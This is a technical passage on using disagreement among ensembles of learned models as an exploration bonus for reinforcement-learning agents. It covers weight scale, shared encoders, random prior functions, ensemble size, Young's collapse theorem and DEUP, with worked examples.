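An agent that explores only for the bonus needs to rank unvisited places correctly, but it doesn't need the exact size of the disagreement. A wrong $\alpha$ multiplies the disagreement of every unvisited place by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. This may be why disagreement has worked in many exploration tests even though nobody matched the initial weights to the environment.

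The ranking can still be wrong if some weights are more uncertain than others. Suppose a model has three weights and the data have determined only the first. The second has a true variance of 1, and the third, which is almost certainly small, has a variance of 0.01. The correct variance is 1 for the input $(1,1,0)$ and $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$ for $(1,0,2)$. An ensemble that starts all its weights at the same scale reverses this ranking, because its disagreement is four times as large for $(1,0,2)$ as for $(1,1,0)$.

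The scale of disagreement also matters when an agent compares an unvisited place with a noisy one. Under the $s/n$ rule, an agent switches from a screen with noise variance 4 to an untried action after 4 visits if disagreement about the action is 1, but after 400 visits if it is 0.01.

Disagreement can fade even where no data arrive. Many programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The data counteract this shrinkage only in the directions they cover. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies a weight that the data do not determine by 0.99999. After 100,000 steps, the disagreement due to that weight has fallen by 86%, although the agent has learned nothing about it.

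### When the members share an encoder

Members can only disagree about differences that reach them. In Plan2Explore, all five members receive latent states from the same world model. If its encoder $e$ maps a new scene $x'$ to the same latent state as a familiar scene $x$, then for any member $g_i$ and action $a$,

$$g_i(e(x'), a) = g_i(e(x), a).$$

If the encoder represents a new scene and a familiar one identically, the ensemble members disagree equally about both. For example, a robot may have opened a brown door a thousand times in a building where colour never mattered. If its encoder ignores colour, the members will agree that an otherwise identical green door will open, even if it is locked. Adding members or varying their initial weights wouldn't help, because none of them receives the colour.

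Plan2Explore's decoder encourages the encoder to keep such details, but only in images the agent has collected. The encoder can learn to distinguish the green door once the robot has seen it, but until then the bonus doesn't specifically reward going there. Giving each ensemble member its own encoder would make the members more independent, but would require training several large networks instead of one.

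The evidence for this problem is indirect. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes earlier research on "feature collapse", in which a network's internal features become more alike during training and its predictions become overconfident. That research wasn't about exploring agents, and how often a shared encoder prevents Plan2Explore from detecting something new is an open question.

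### Do larger networks disagree less?

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that the members of an ensemble disagreed less as they grew, although larger networks can fit the same data in more ways and so might be expected to disagree more. They trained ensembles of ten networks to classify images, varying the size of the networks and the number of training images, and measured disagreement by the information-gain formula for ensembles. On MNIST digits, disagreement fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, it was low for large networks with few training images, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to be highest.

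They also tested whether ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed more on unfamiliar images, using photographs of house numbers. For large networks with plenty of training data, disagreement separated the two kinds of image well. For large networks with little data and small networks with a lot of data, disagreement was lower on average for the house numbers, and using it to detect them worked worse than guessing.

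An exploring agent often starts with large networks and little data, so this failure could affect it just when it most needs to explore. But part of the effect may come from how long the networks trained. Fellaji and Pennerath used a fixed number of passes through the data, 200 for CIFAR-10. Counting repeats, a network trained on 100 images therefore saw 20,000 examples, while one trained on the full set of 50,000 images saw 10 million. Networks that have trained so briefly may agree because their outputs have barely changed. These tests also used classifiers, while most exploration ensembles predict continuous features.

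#### Scale and ranking

Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment with networks of different widths. Wider networks disagreed less about familiar digits and also about pictures of clothing, which were not in their training data. But their disagreement distinguished the clothing from the digits slightly better. In this case, disagreement was smaller overall but still higher for clothing than for digits, so an agent exploring only for the bonus might do no worse. An agent that adds the bonus to an outside reward would need a larger weight $\beta$ to keep exploring as much.

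Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself behave like an ensemble. If its output is the average of $M$ independent parts, each with variance $v$ between training runs, the variance between whole networks is only $v/M$. To demonstrate this with explicit averages, Kirsch trained ten groups of networks on four points from a noisy sine curve. Disagreement between the groups' average predictions shrank as the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, even far from the data.

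In another test, Kirsch selected ten different sets of connections within a single wide network and treated them as an ensemble. They disagreed about as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This fits the explanation that hidden averaging causes the loss of disagreement in wide networks, though Kirsch says it doesn't prove it.

#### A theory of what the variance measures

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer a more exact account for a simplified network. Its first layer computes fixed random features of the input, and only the last layer learns. All members train on the same data and differ only in their random features. When each member has more features than training examples and fits the data exactly, the average of infinitely many members equals the prediction $h_\infty$ of one infinitely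 wide network. The variance between members is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big].$$

The variance of the ensemble's predictions is the average squared amount by which a member's prediction would change if the member became infinitely wide. It measures the effect of adding capacity, which need not match the effect of adding data. When the random features are Gaussian, the variance is proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, so in that special case it does measure ignorance. Dern and colleagues argue that features in common neural networks don't behave this way.

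Their result also depends on starting the last layer's weights at zero, which makes wide members agree almost completely. If those weights started at random values with standard deviation $\alpha$, Young's formula would include a second source of disagreement. As the network widened, this source would approach $\alpha^2$ times the Gaussian-process uncertainty instead of vanishing. Wide networks can therefore disagree in principle, but the amount would again depend on a scale that the programmer chooses.

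### Adding a random prior function

Osband and colleagues make disagreement in unvisited places a deliberate part of the design. In their method, each member is the sum of a network that learns and a random function that never changes. The program builds each member in four steps:

1. It draws a random prior function $p_k$, typically a network with fixed random weights.
2. It makes a slightly different copy of the data, by bootstrapping or by adding noise to the outcomes.
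3. It trains a second network $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits this copy.
4. It uses the sum as the member's prediction.

Where the agent has plenty of data, each trained network learns to correct the error in its own prior function, so the ensemble members agree. Elsewhere, their different prior functions make them disagree, unless the corrections they learned happen to carry over there.

For linear models, this gives exact samples from the agent's belief. Suppose the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the agent initially believes that each weight is Gaussian with variance $\lambda$. To produce one member, the program draws prior weights $\tilde\theta$ from that belief, adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome to get $\tilde y_i$, and solves

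$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top(\tilde\theta + \theta)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} \lVert \theta \rVert^2 .$$

Osband and colleagues prove that $\tilde\theta + \theta$ is then a sample from the correct Bayesian posterior. The ensemble members therefore meet the assumption needed to link disagreement to information gain.

The simplest case has a single weight, an input of 1, one observed outcome and $\sigma^2 = \lambda = 1$. The solution is $\theta = (\tilde y - \tilde\theta)/2$, so the member's final weight is $(\tilde y + \tilde\theta)/2$. Its variance is $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$, the same as Bayes' rule gives. Without the added noise, or with the same prior weight for every member, the variance would be only 0.25. Before any observation, each member's weight is its prior weight, so the variance is 1, matching the prior variance.

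With prior functions, programmers no longer have to use the initial weights both to start training and to express uncertainty. But the proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and programmers still have to choose the size of the prior functions and what they receive as input. If each prior function receives only the latent state from a shared encoder, the green door still gets the same predictions as the brown one.

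#### Evidence from a grid world

Osband and colleagues applied the method to ensembles that predict value. Without the prior functions, all members may predict a value of zero until the agent finds a reward, as with the value estimates of Filos and colleagues. A dynamics ensemble can fail in a similar way. If a light has stayed off in every transition so far, all members may predict that it will stay off when the agent presses a switch for the first time.

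*A Unified Scaling Law for Bootstrapped DQNs* (Knyazhitskiy, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tested value ensembles on DeepSea, an $n \times n$ grid with one reward in the far corner. Only one path leads to the reward, and each correct step carries a small penalty, so an agent that follows immediate reward avoids that path. Agents with prior functions could solve grids about 1.5 times as large as agents without them. In runs that never found the reward, disagreement among ensemble members was about a tenth as large without prior functions as with them.

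A simple formula roughly describes the chance that an ensemble of $K$ members finds the reward:

$$1 - (1 - \psi^n)^K .$$

The fitted value of $\psi$ was 0.80 without prior functions and 0.87 with them. For ten members on a $10 \times 10$ grid, the formula gives success rates of 68% and 94%, respectively. The actual results varied several times more than the formula predicts. The thesis also covers only one type of environment, and its ensembles predict value instead of dynamics. It supports the idea that lasting disagreement helps exploration, but it doesn't show how much prior functions would improve Plan2Explore.

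### Training members to disagree

A programmer could also reward the members for differing. For squared error, the ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their variance:

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 .$$

Joint training trains the ensemble as a single model, minimising the left-hand side. Compared with training each member separately, this rewards disagreement.

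The members can receive this reward without representing different explanations of the data. Suppose the correct answer is 1. Two members that predict 0.9 and 1.1 have a correct average and a variance of 0.01. Two that predict 0 and 2 have the same average but a variance of 1. Joint training gives both pairs an error of zero. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. It would give an exploring agent a large bonus in places it already knows well.

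They tested it by multiplying the variance term by a weight ranging from 0 (separate training) to 1 (joint training). On four tabular datasets, disagreement rose sharply as the weight approached 1, often far above the ensemble's own squared error. Much of this disagreement was artificial, because some members always predicted too high and others too low. Removing these constant offsets typically eliminated about half of the disagreement under joint training without changing the ensemble's predictions.

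Joint training also reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, for all eight network designs tested. For five ResNet-18 networks, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 62.7%. A weight above 1 is even worse, because two members can then lower their loss without limit by moving apart in opposite directions.

Milder pressure to disagree might avoid collusion, and Jeffares and colleagues suggest that partly joint training may be worth studying. But it may not help large networks much. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that ensembles of small models improve as their members become more diverse, while ensembles of large models improve as their members become less diverse. A further difficulty for exploration is that the weight on disagreement would help determine the size of the bonus.

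### How many members are enough?

Even if the members are perfect samples from the agent's belief, five of them give only a rough estimate of its variance. For one feature with Gaussian predictions, the estimated variance has a relative standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}},$$

which is about 0.71 for five members. It is 0.47 for ten and 0.25 for 32, the number MAX used for continuous control. Dividing by $K$ instead of $K-1$ when calculating the variance doesn't change these relative errors.

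With five members, the variance estimate falls below a quarter of its expected value about 9% of the time, so some unfamiliar places will look well known by chance. Five members can also rank places in the wrong order. If the true variance is twice as high in one place as in another, and the members' predictions for the two places are independent, this happens 26% of the time. If the true variance is ten times as high, it happens about 2% of the time.

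Predicting more features makes the estimate of the total variance more accurate if the members' errors are independent across features. The estimate's relative error is then divided by the square root of the number of features, so for Plan2Explore's 1,024 features it would be about 2%. But image features tend to vary together, and if the members differ along only one direction, the error stays at 71% however many features they predict.

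Chance agreement can also last, because the members' weights stay fixed while the agent acts, and evaluating them again at the same place gives the same disagreement. If all five happen to make similar predictions about an unvisited room, the agent gets little bonus for going there until training elsewhere changes those predictions. Retraining from new random weights, as MAX did in its continuous tasks, can produce predictions that differ.

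Sampling error falls slowly as the ensemble grows. Halving the error of a five-member ensemble takes 17 members, and reducing it to 10% takes 201. In the DeepSea tests, Knyazhitskiy found that adding members beyond about ten brought diminishing returns, and that a small ensemble with prior functions could solve grids that an ensemble five times as large could not solve without them.

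## Can the models agree while there is still something to learn?

Small ensembles sometimes agree by chance, and adding members makes this less likely. But an ensemble of any size can agree because every member has learned the same incomplete answer. In that case, training has worked as intended, and more data of the same kind won't make the members disagree again.

### Models that share the same error

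Suppose an agent slides a block across a table at a speed $x$ between −1 and 1, where the sign gives the direction. Because of friction, the block travels a distance of $x^2$ in suitable units. Each ensemble member predicts this distance with a straight line in $x$. If the agent tries all speeds equally often, the line with the lowest squared error is flat and predicts $1/3$ everywhere. At full speed the true distance is 1, so this line's squared error there is 0.44. After 10,000 noiseless pushes, the variance of the bootstrapped members' predictions is below 0.0001 at every speed.

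For a member $f$ whose predictions vary around an average $h$ from one training run to the next, the expected squared error on a new outcome has three parts:

$$s + (h-\mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f),$$

where $s$ is the noise variance and $\mu$ is the true mean. Disagreement estimates only the last part. The middle part is the shared error, which is 0.44 for the block at full speed.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show how restricting the models can make them agree. In their example, a learner has to draw a rectangle that contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the data agree on how to classify two new points. If the learner may also tilt the rectangles, some that fit the same data disagree about both points.

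Large neural networks can represent almost any function, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider this problem negligible for them. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) disagree in *DEUP*, arguing that gradient descent, regularisation and limited training time keep networks from using their full capacity, especially when data are scarce. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same error, the variance of their predictions doesn't reveal it.

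*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, shows this with a deep ensemble on synthetic data. The data contained almost no noise, but the ensemble overestimated the noise and underestimated its epistemic uncertainty, because its noise estimate included the members' shared error. An agent that divides disagreement by this noise estimate would be even less likely to explore what its models get wrong.

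It is less clear how much of the total uncertainty ensembles miss. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that they capture the part due to randomness in training, which appears to be the larger part. But that part doesn't include errors that are the same in every training run.

#### The bunch of keys

Pathak and colleagues treat this kind of agreement as an advantage, because it would stop their robot arm from returning to the bunch of keys. They list difficulty, noisy motors and inherent randomness as sources of unpredictability. In each case, they expect the ensemble members to converge on the mean and the agent to stop exploring what it can't predict.

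Shyam and colleagues, by contrast, write that if some aspect of the environment is hard to learn, MAX's ensemble members will disagree about it and the agent will collect more data there.

Both predictions can be right, depending on why the task is hard. If the members could learn how the keys move but need many examples, they may disagree for a long time, and the agent keeps practising. If they can't represent the motion at all, they may settle on the same average and the agent leaves. Leaving is sensible if the models will never improve, but the agent would also leave if a larger network could learn the motion from the same data. Agreement alone can't tell it which is the case. (Weak models don't always agree, either. Networks with different starting weights can settle on different wrong answers, which keeps the bonus high.)

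The keys may also be unpredictable because of what the camera can't see. Suppose a difference in a key's starting position doubles with every collision. A difference of 0.001, too small for the camera to detect, grows to about 1 after ten collisions. Even a perfect model would need a better camera to predict where the key ends up.

### Missing memory

Models can also fail to learn something that the agent has already seen. Suppose a screen shows black, black, white, white, and repeats this forever. Each picture is the opposite of the one two before it, so anyone who remembers the last two pictures can predict the next one perfectly.

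An ensemble whose members receive only the current picture can't predict the next one. Whether the current picture is black or white, the next is black half the time and white the other half. If black is 0 and white is 1, every member learns to predict 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, just as it would for a fair coin. Their disagreement fades, so the agent leaves the screen even though it could have learned to predict it completely.

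More members, more data or larger networks wouldn't help, because the members still wouldn't see the missing picture. Comparing whole predicted distributions, as MAX does, wouldn't help either, because all the members predict the same 50% chance.

Giving each member the last two pictures solves this problem, but it isn't enough when the next picture depends on what the screen showed 100 steps ago. Plan2Explore is better suited to such cases because its recurrent network carries information forward in the latent state. Training also encourages the network to keep information about the previous picture, because it makes the next one easier to predict. If the network doesn't learn to keep this information, all five ensemble members receive the same incomplete latent state.

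Giving some members more history than others could reveal missing memory and keep the agent from leaving too early, but the agent might then never leave. Suppose three of five members see one picture and predict 0.5, while the other two see both pictures and correctly predict 1. The variance is 0.06. The one-picture members can never learn the pattern, so the bonus stays at 0.06 however long the agent watches.

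### Agreement about the mean

Ensemble members that agree on the average outcome may still have learned little about other possible outcomes. The variance of their mean predictions is then zero. MAX is meant to improve on this measure by comparing the members' whole predicted distributions.

#### Rare outcomes

Suppose pulling a lever opens a trapdoor once in 1,000 pulls on average. After 200 pulls, the chance that the agent has never seen it open is $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. If it hasn't, no bootstrap sample contains an open trapdoor, so tabular members all predict that it will never open. Their means and distributions are identical, so both bonuses are exactly zero.

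A learner with an exact belief would be less sure. If it initially considered every probability equally likely, it would now put the chance of the trapdoor opening at 1 in 202. Its expected information gain from the next pull would be about 0.002 nats, nearly as much as from another flip of a coin that had landed heads on 100 of 200 flips. The trapdoor might also lead to a large unexplored area, in which case a pull that opened it would be worth much more.

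MAX's divergence is more useful when some members have seen the rare outcome. The table compares two pairs of members.

| Predicted probabilities | Variance | Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 1% | 0.000025 | 0.0035 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

The variance is 100 times larger for the second pair, but the information gain is only 1.4 times larger. An agent that follows variance would almost ignore whether the trapdoor can open at all.

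#### The size of the noise

Members can also disagree about how noisy a place is, which the variance of their means doesn't measure. Suppose two members both predict a mean of 0, but one predicts a variance of 0.01 and the other a variance of 1. A single observation will often show which is right, and the exact information gain is about 0.43 nats.

MAX's formula for continuous states doesn't capture this gain either. Without muting, it gives about −0.09, which would penalise the agent for going somewhere informative. The value can be negative because the formula uses order-2 entropy, which, unlike ordinary entropy, can be lower for a mixture than the average for its members. With MAX's actual setting, $\lambda = 0.1$, and an upper bound of 1 on the variance, the result is positive but only about 0.0002.

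The members are also all limited to predicting a single Gaussian. If a ball always rolls to either −1 or 1, with equal probability, the best Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Every member can agree on this distribution, which gives the ball a 38% chance of stopping within 0.5 of zero, even though it never stops there. MAX compares the members' whole distributions, but those distributions can only be Gaussian.

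### The collapse theorem

The ensemble members in these examples can't observe or can't represent something important. Young shows that members can agree while there is still something to learn, even if they make the best possible predictions from the data they receive.

Young's example has two regions, pictured here as lamps, and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Lamp A flashes 0 or 1 at random, regardless of the hidden bit. Lamp B shows the hidden bit, but shows the wrong value with probability $\varepsilon$. A learner that has watched only lamp A has to predict lamp B.

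Lamp A provides no information about the hidden bit, however long the learner watches it. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner's total uncertainty about lamp B is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. Lamp B's errors account for 0.325 nats of this, which would remain even if the learner knew the hidden bit. The other 0.368 nats are epistemic, because they come from not knowing the hidden bit.

#### Why every member hedges

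Young trains the ensemble on many separate tasks, each with its own hidden bit. Each training example has 12 flashes from lamp A as the input and one flash from lamp B as the target, so the members are trained on flashes from lamp B, but only in other tasks.

Suppose a member predicts a 90% chance that lamp B will show 1. If the hidden bit is 1, this is the correct probability, and the average log loss is 0.325. If the hidden bit is 0, the average loss is 2.083. The input doesn't reveal which case applies, so the member's overall loss is the average of the two, 1.204. A member that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693, and any other prediction has a higher loss.

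Training therefore pushes every member towards 50%. This is the right prediction, but agreement on it hides that the answer is either 90% or 10%. To represent this uncertainty, half of the members would have to predict 90% and the other half 10%. Their average would still be 50%, and the information-gain formula would give the correct disagreement of 0.368 nats. But each of them would have a higher loss than a member that predicts 50%, so training removes the disagreement that would show the uncertainty.

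The same happens under the assumptions of Young's collapse theorem, described earlier. The true epistemic uncertainty is a property of the problem, so training doesn't change it.

#### The simulation

Young tested the theorem on this example with ensembles of eight small networks. The members' average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. These figures are averages over ten separately trained ensembles, with little variation between them.

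Even the early value reflected the networks' random starting weights, so it was close to the truth only by coincidence. Testing the predictions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because across many tasks half of lamp B's readings are 1, as the members predict.

### How far does the theorem reach?

Young's paper doesn't test reinforcement learning. Unlike its learners, most exploring agents usually explore a single environment, where the hidden bit never changes, and they can go and look at lamp B.

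In a single environment, the members receive no data from lamp B until the agent goes there, so nothing trains them to predict 50%. Their disagreement about the lamp depends largely on their initial weights, as in Young's other theorem. It may be large enough to send the agent there, and then the members can learn the hidden bit. The collapse theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent like the one in the 2019 disagreement paper will ignore places it has never visited.

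The theorem is more relevant if the environment changes between episodes, as the MiniGrid layouts did. Suppose a key is placed behind the left or the right door with equal probability at the start of each episode. Every member eventually predicts a 50% chance that it is behind the left door, so the bonus doesn't reward the agent for opening that door to find out.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the agent is for. If it is collecting data to train a world model, it has already learned the rule for placing keys and can reasonably move on. If it needs to find the key, it should open the door. Disagreement between dynamics models reflects uncertainty about the rules of the environment, and an agent can know these rules perfectly without knowing the environment's current state.

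#### An agent has to go to the right place

If the agent went to lamp B, seeing a single flash would reduce its epistemic uncertainty about the next one from 0.368 to 0.146 nats, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But an agent that follows disagreement goes there only if the ensemble members disagree about lamp B, and a collapsed ensemble gives the agent almost no bonus for going.

The agent might still come across lamp B by accident. Young calculates how long this could take if a fraction $\eta$ of the observations come from lamp B. At least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains as long as the number of observations $n$ satisfies

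$$n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \tfrac12 .$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and one observation in 10,000 comes from lamp B, this holds for the first 7,800 observations. An agent that goes straight to lamp B gets more than halfway to the answer with a single observation.

### Reducible by which data?

Researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young proves that this definition can conflict with the information-gain formula they use to measure epistemic uncertainty. For the learner that watches lamp A, the formula gives 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty, but more data from lamp A would never remove any of it.

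Young concludes that uncertainty isn't reducible or irreducible in itself, and that it depends on which data the learner can gather. This gives three categories:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if the learner knows the hidden bit, like the errors of lamp B.
- Some epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data of the same kind.
- Other epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source, like the uncertainty about the hidden bit.

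An observation can even create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two coins have landed out of sight and a learner is trying to predict the second. Knowing the first wouldn't help. Then a sensor reports whether the two coins match. The learner is as unsure about the second coin as before, but now knowing the first would reveal it. By the information-gain formula, the learner's epistemic uncertainty about the second coin has risen from 0 to 0.693 nats.

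Young anticipates the objection that nobody takes the definition so literally, and that most researchers call uncertainty "reducible" if data from any source could in principle remove it. Young replies that this already makes reducibility depend on the available data, and that many systems still act on the literal definition. For example, a program may respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples from the same source.

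This criticism applies less to exploration, whose purpose is to collect data from new places. For an exploring agent, only the data it can reach are relevant. If lamp B is in a locked room and the agent has no key, the agent's uncertainty about the hidden bit is epistemic, but no exploration policy can reduce it. If the agent later finds a key, it can reduce this uncertainty, although neither lamp has changed.

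### Noise relative to a model

Another response is that the ensemble has measured epistemic uncertainty correctly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the inputs, the possible outputs, the models under consideration and the source of the data. In one of their examples, two classes overlap when the learner has only one feature, so some of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Adding a second feature separates the classes, so that uncertainty can be resolved.

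By this standard, the black-and-white screen is random for members that receive only one picture. Adding the previous picture removes the noise but gives the members more to learn at first, because they must predict what follows four pairs of pictures instead of two single pictures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note more generally that adding features reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty.

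Defining noise as whatever the current models can't learn from their current inputs is consistent, but it weakens the main claim for disagreement bonuses, which is that they disappear on irreducible noise. Under this definition, a bonus that has disappeared doesn't show whether that part of the world is random or the agent needs better models or inputs.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that most methods ignore uncertainty about whether the models are suitable. Measuring this uncertainty would require comparing many families of models, which they don't consider practical.

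### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues propose measuring epistemic uncertainty by what the agent's model gets wrong, instead of by how much several models differ. They define it as the excess risk, which is the model's expected error minus the error of the best possible predictor. With squared error, the excess risk of a prediction $f$ is

$$\big(s + (f-\mu)^2\big) - s = (f-\mu)^2 .$$

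Excess risk includes error that all members of an ensemble would share. For the block at full speed, it is 0.44, while disagreement is almost zero.

An agent doesn't know $\mu$, so it can't calculate the excess risk directly. Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) estimates it in four steps:

1. When a new observation arrives, the learner records its main model's error before training on that observation.
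2. A second model, the error predictor, learns to predict such errors.
3. The learner subtracts an estimate of the noise from the predicted error. The result is its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.
4. The main model trains on the new observation.

The error has to be measured before the model trains on the new data, because afterwards it is usually too low. The error predictor also has to keep up with a model that keeps improving, so Lahlou and colleagues give it extra information, such as how much data the model has near the input and how much an ensemble disagrees there. They found that the input alone wasn't enough.

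#### The noise estimate

DEUP requires an estimate of how much of the error is noise, and Lahlou and colleagues consider three situations. If the environment is known to have no noise, the estimate is zero. If the learner can repeat the same input several times, it can estimate the noise from the variance of the outcomes. Otherwise, it can use the whole predicted error as a cautious upper limit on epistemic uncertainty, which is reasonable for ranking places if the noise is about the same everywhere.

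The last option again draws the agent to a noisy TV, because it only replaces a prediction-error bonus with a prediction of that bonus.

Repeating inputs would solve this in a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but an agent with a camera can rarely repeat an input. Repetition also wouldn't solve the missing-memory problem. If the learner repeatedly gives its model a black picture as input and records what comes next, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. The model's expected error is also 0.25, so DEUP estimates zero epistemic uncertainty, as the ensemble does.

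DEUP can also keep an agent exploring something its model will never learn. Suppose the agent pushes the block only at full speed, in both directions, because the error there is highest. Its straight-line model then learns to predict a distance of 1 at every speed. The error at full speed disappears, but the squared error at zero speed rises from 0.11 to 1. If the agent returns to slow pushes, the model gets worse at fast ones, and the agent can alternate between the two forever.

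Lahlou and colleagues expect neural networks to do better, because networks can use more of their capacity as they get more data. A bonus for learning progress would avoid the trap differently, by rewarding the agent only while its model improves.

#### Evidence for DEUP

Lahlou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how well each uncertainty estimate ranked the errors on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers. DEUP did somewhat better than a deep ensemble, with a rank correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.38, averaged over three runs. The two were equally good at telling the house numbers apart from the familiar photographs.

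They also tested DEUP as an exploration bonus on CartPole, a simple task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Over five runs, an agent using DEUP learned faster than agents that explored with random actions, dropout or an ensemble of value functions. Lahlou and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The error predictor estimated errors in the agent's predictions of future reward, not in a dynamics model, so the test doesn't show how DEUP would compare with Plan2Explore. They leave open how to estimate the noise when a learner has no other source for it and can't repeat an input.
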